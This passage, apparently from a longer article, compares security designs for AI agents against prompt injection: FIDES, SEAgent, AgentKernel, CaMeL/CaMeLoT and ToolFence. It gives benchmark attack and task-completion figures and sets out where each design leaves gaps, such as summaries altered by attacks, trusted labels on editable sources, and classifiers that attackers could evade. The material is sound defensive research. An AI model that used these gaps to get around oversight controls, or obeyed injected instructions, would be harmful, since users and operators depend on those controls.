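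FIDES assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context. This is safe but restrictive, because after the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted too, and it can no longer take actions that require trusted input. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and gives the model only the variables' names, which it can pass to another tool or to a quarantined model.

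The agent can also limit which answers the quarantined model can give. For example, when asked whether an email requests a meeting, the model can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. This table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

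| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four groups, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and an unprotected agent completed 84%. Part of this loss was intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. GPT-4o also confused variable names. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, made better use of FIDES. With policy checks off, its completion rate was only 6.3 percentage points lower in FIDES than in an ordinary agent.

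With the policy checks on, Costa and colleagues recorded no successful attacks. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The researchers did not count attacks that their policies allowed, such as some harmless-looking Slack messages, or attacks that only changed the text of an answer. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but a user could still have received a false summary.

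Someone also has to supply the labels. For this test, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know in advance which data future attacks will use. It can infer some labels, such as an email's readers from its addresses, but Costa and colleagues note that the sender may have shared the content more widely.

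### Mandatory access control for agents

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot relax. SELinux adds this to Linux. In January 2026, Ji and colleagues presented SEAgent, which adapts the idea to agents. It records how information moves between users, agents, tools and stored documents, and checks each path against a list of forbidden ones.

Every tool has five labels, including ones for how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that changes or runs something of at least moderate sensitivity. It would probably have stopped the attacker in the smart-home example, but it would also have blocked the daughter's access.

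On AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured task completion on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how much SEAgent's protection reduces it on AgentDojo. The reduction could be large, because many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks also require acting on outside information. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, the ordinary agent made the right calls 73% of the time and SEAgent 68%. The researchers turned policy enforcement off in a test with several cooperating agents, so those results don't show how enforcement affects task completion.

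For these tests, a language model assigned the labels and people checked them. Two false alarms came from a Wikipedia tool labelled "unfiltered". The researchers say that labelling it as trusted would have prevented both. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the trusted label could also let an injected instruction through.

### AgentKernel

AgentKernel, which Zou and colleagues proposed in September 2026, would go further. It checks an agent's identity, labels and filters incoming content, tracks those labels in memory, and limits what tools can do. An agent has a permission only if the developer, the operator and the rules for the current situation all allow it:

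*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

If the developer allows an agent to read invoices and send emails, but the operator allows it only to read invoices, the agent cannot send emails. Adding another set of rules can therefore only reduce what the agent may do.

Before a tool runs, AgentKernel turns these permissions into a list of files and network addresses. It enforces the list with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. The restrictions also apply to any program the tool starts. Like Chromium's sandbox, this part of AgentKernel relies on the operating system to enforce its restrictions.

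Other parts of AgentKernel use a model to judge whether a text is an attack or whether an action suits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could find text that their classifier misses, and that the whole system fails if an agent has another route to its tools or stored data. They base their security argument on the design and do not report how many tasks agents complete under it.

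The four systems differ in what they enforce and who has to configure them:

| System | What it enforces | Measured cost in completed tasks | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | a fixed plan, and policies on the data in each call | 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench, without policies | programmers, in Python |
| FIDES | limits on what untrusted or confidential data can affect | 34 points on AgentDojo with GPT-4o | whoever sets up the tools and labels their data |
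| SEAgent | a ban on certain paths between sources and tools | about 5 points on API-Bank | developers label the tools, and administrators add rules |
| AgentKernel | shared limits on identity, input, memory and tools | none reported | developers and operators |

The costs come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show which system is most practical.

### Actions that nobody can undo

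Steinder and Franke want the platform to sort tool calls by whether their effects can be reversed, compensated for, or neither. The host can help with reversible actions. For example, an agent can edit a copy of a folder, and the harness can replace the original only after the user approves the changes. A mistaken charge needs compensation, such as a refund. Sending someone a confidential letter can be neither reversed nor compensated for, so the harness should require stronger authorization first.

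Business software already pairs steps with compensating actions, such as a booking with a cancellation. Programmers usually write these pairs in advance, when they know the order of the steps and the likely failures. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it may combine them in a way nobody planned for.

Checking the whole plan before it starts avoids some of these problems. CaMeL checks policies one call at a time, so it may discover a forbidden step after earlier ones have taken effect. CaMeLoT examines every possible path through the program before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects an important computer from its network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeLoT rejects it and gives the planning model an example of the problem so that the model can try again. CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan, because it simplifies loops to keep the number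 of paths finite. Rules about values that only become known during the task still have to be checked while the program runs.

### Policies that become programs

Like the 2006 loan program, these security systems could become so configurable that only a programmer can change them. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, and CaMeLoT adds a second policy language based on temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. One of its rules looks like this:

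`AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)`

The rule means that at every step of every path through the program, a direct message may go only to a trusted recipient. The same language can require every open security ticket to be closed eventually, which CaMeL's separate checks cannot express naturally. But a finance manager probably could not write or check such a rule. SEAgent's policies can combine paths, wildcards, text patterns and logical conditions, and more specific rules take priority over general ones.

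If precise permissions take too much work, people may allow everything, as most did with Java's Security Manager. SEAgent makes a milder version of this easy, because a user who is asked for approval can choose to always allow the same pattern, which creates a permanent exception. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap. AgentKernel refuses such actions by default, so a forgotten permission blocks legitimate work.

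A model could write the rules instead, so that nobody has to write a policy for each task. ToolFence uses one model to turn each request into a set of permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the agent later needs a permission it lacks, a second model decides whether to grant it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the task completion rate fell by only 2.0 points. But if the first model misunderstands the request, ToolFence will enforce the wrong permissions, and the second model can also make mistakes.

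Some rules are also hard to state exactly. SELinux can compare labels to decide whether a program may open a file. But a rule against discussing salaries depends on what a text means, and Steinder and Franke say that no formal language can yet express such rules in a form that software can always decide. Current systems often use a model to judge, which makes the result less predictable.

Small sets of general rules avoid much of this. Costa and colleagues used three policies for all of AgentDojo, and Ji and colleagues used four against several kinds of attack. A company could require that account statements go only to addresses in its customer database, and have its own programmers maintain that rule. But if every customer and tool needs its own exceptions, the company will have another complicated program to maintain, and a mistake in it could expose the data it was meant to protect.
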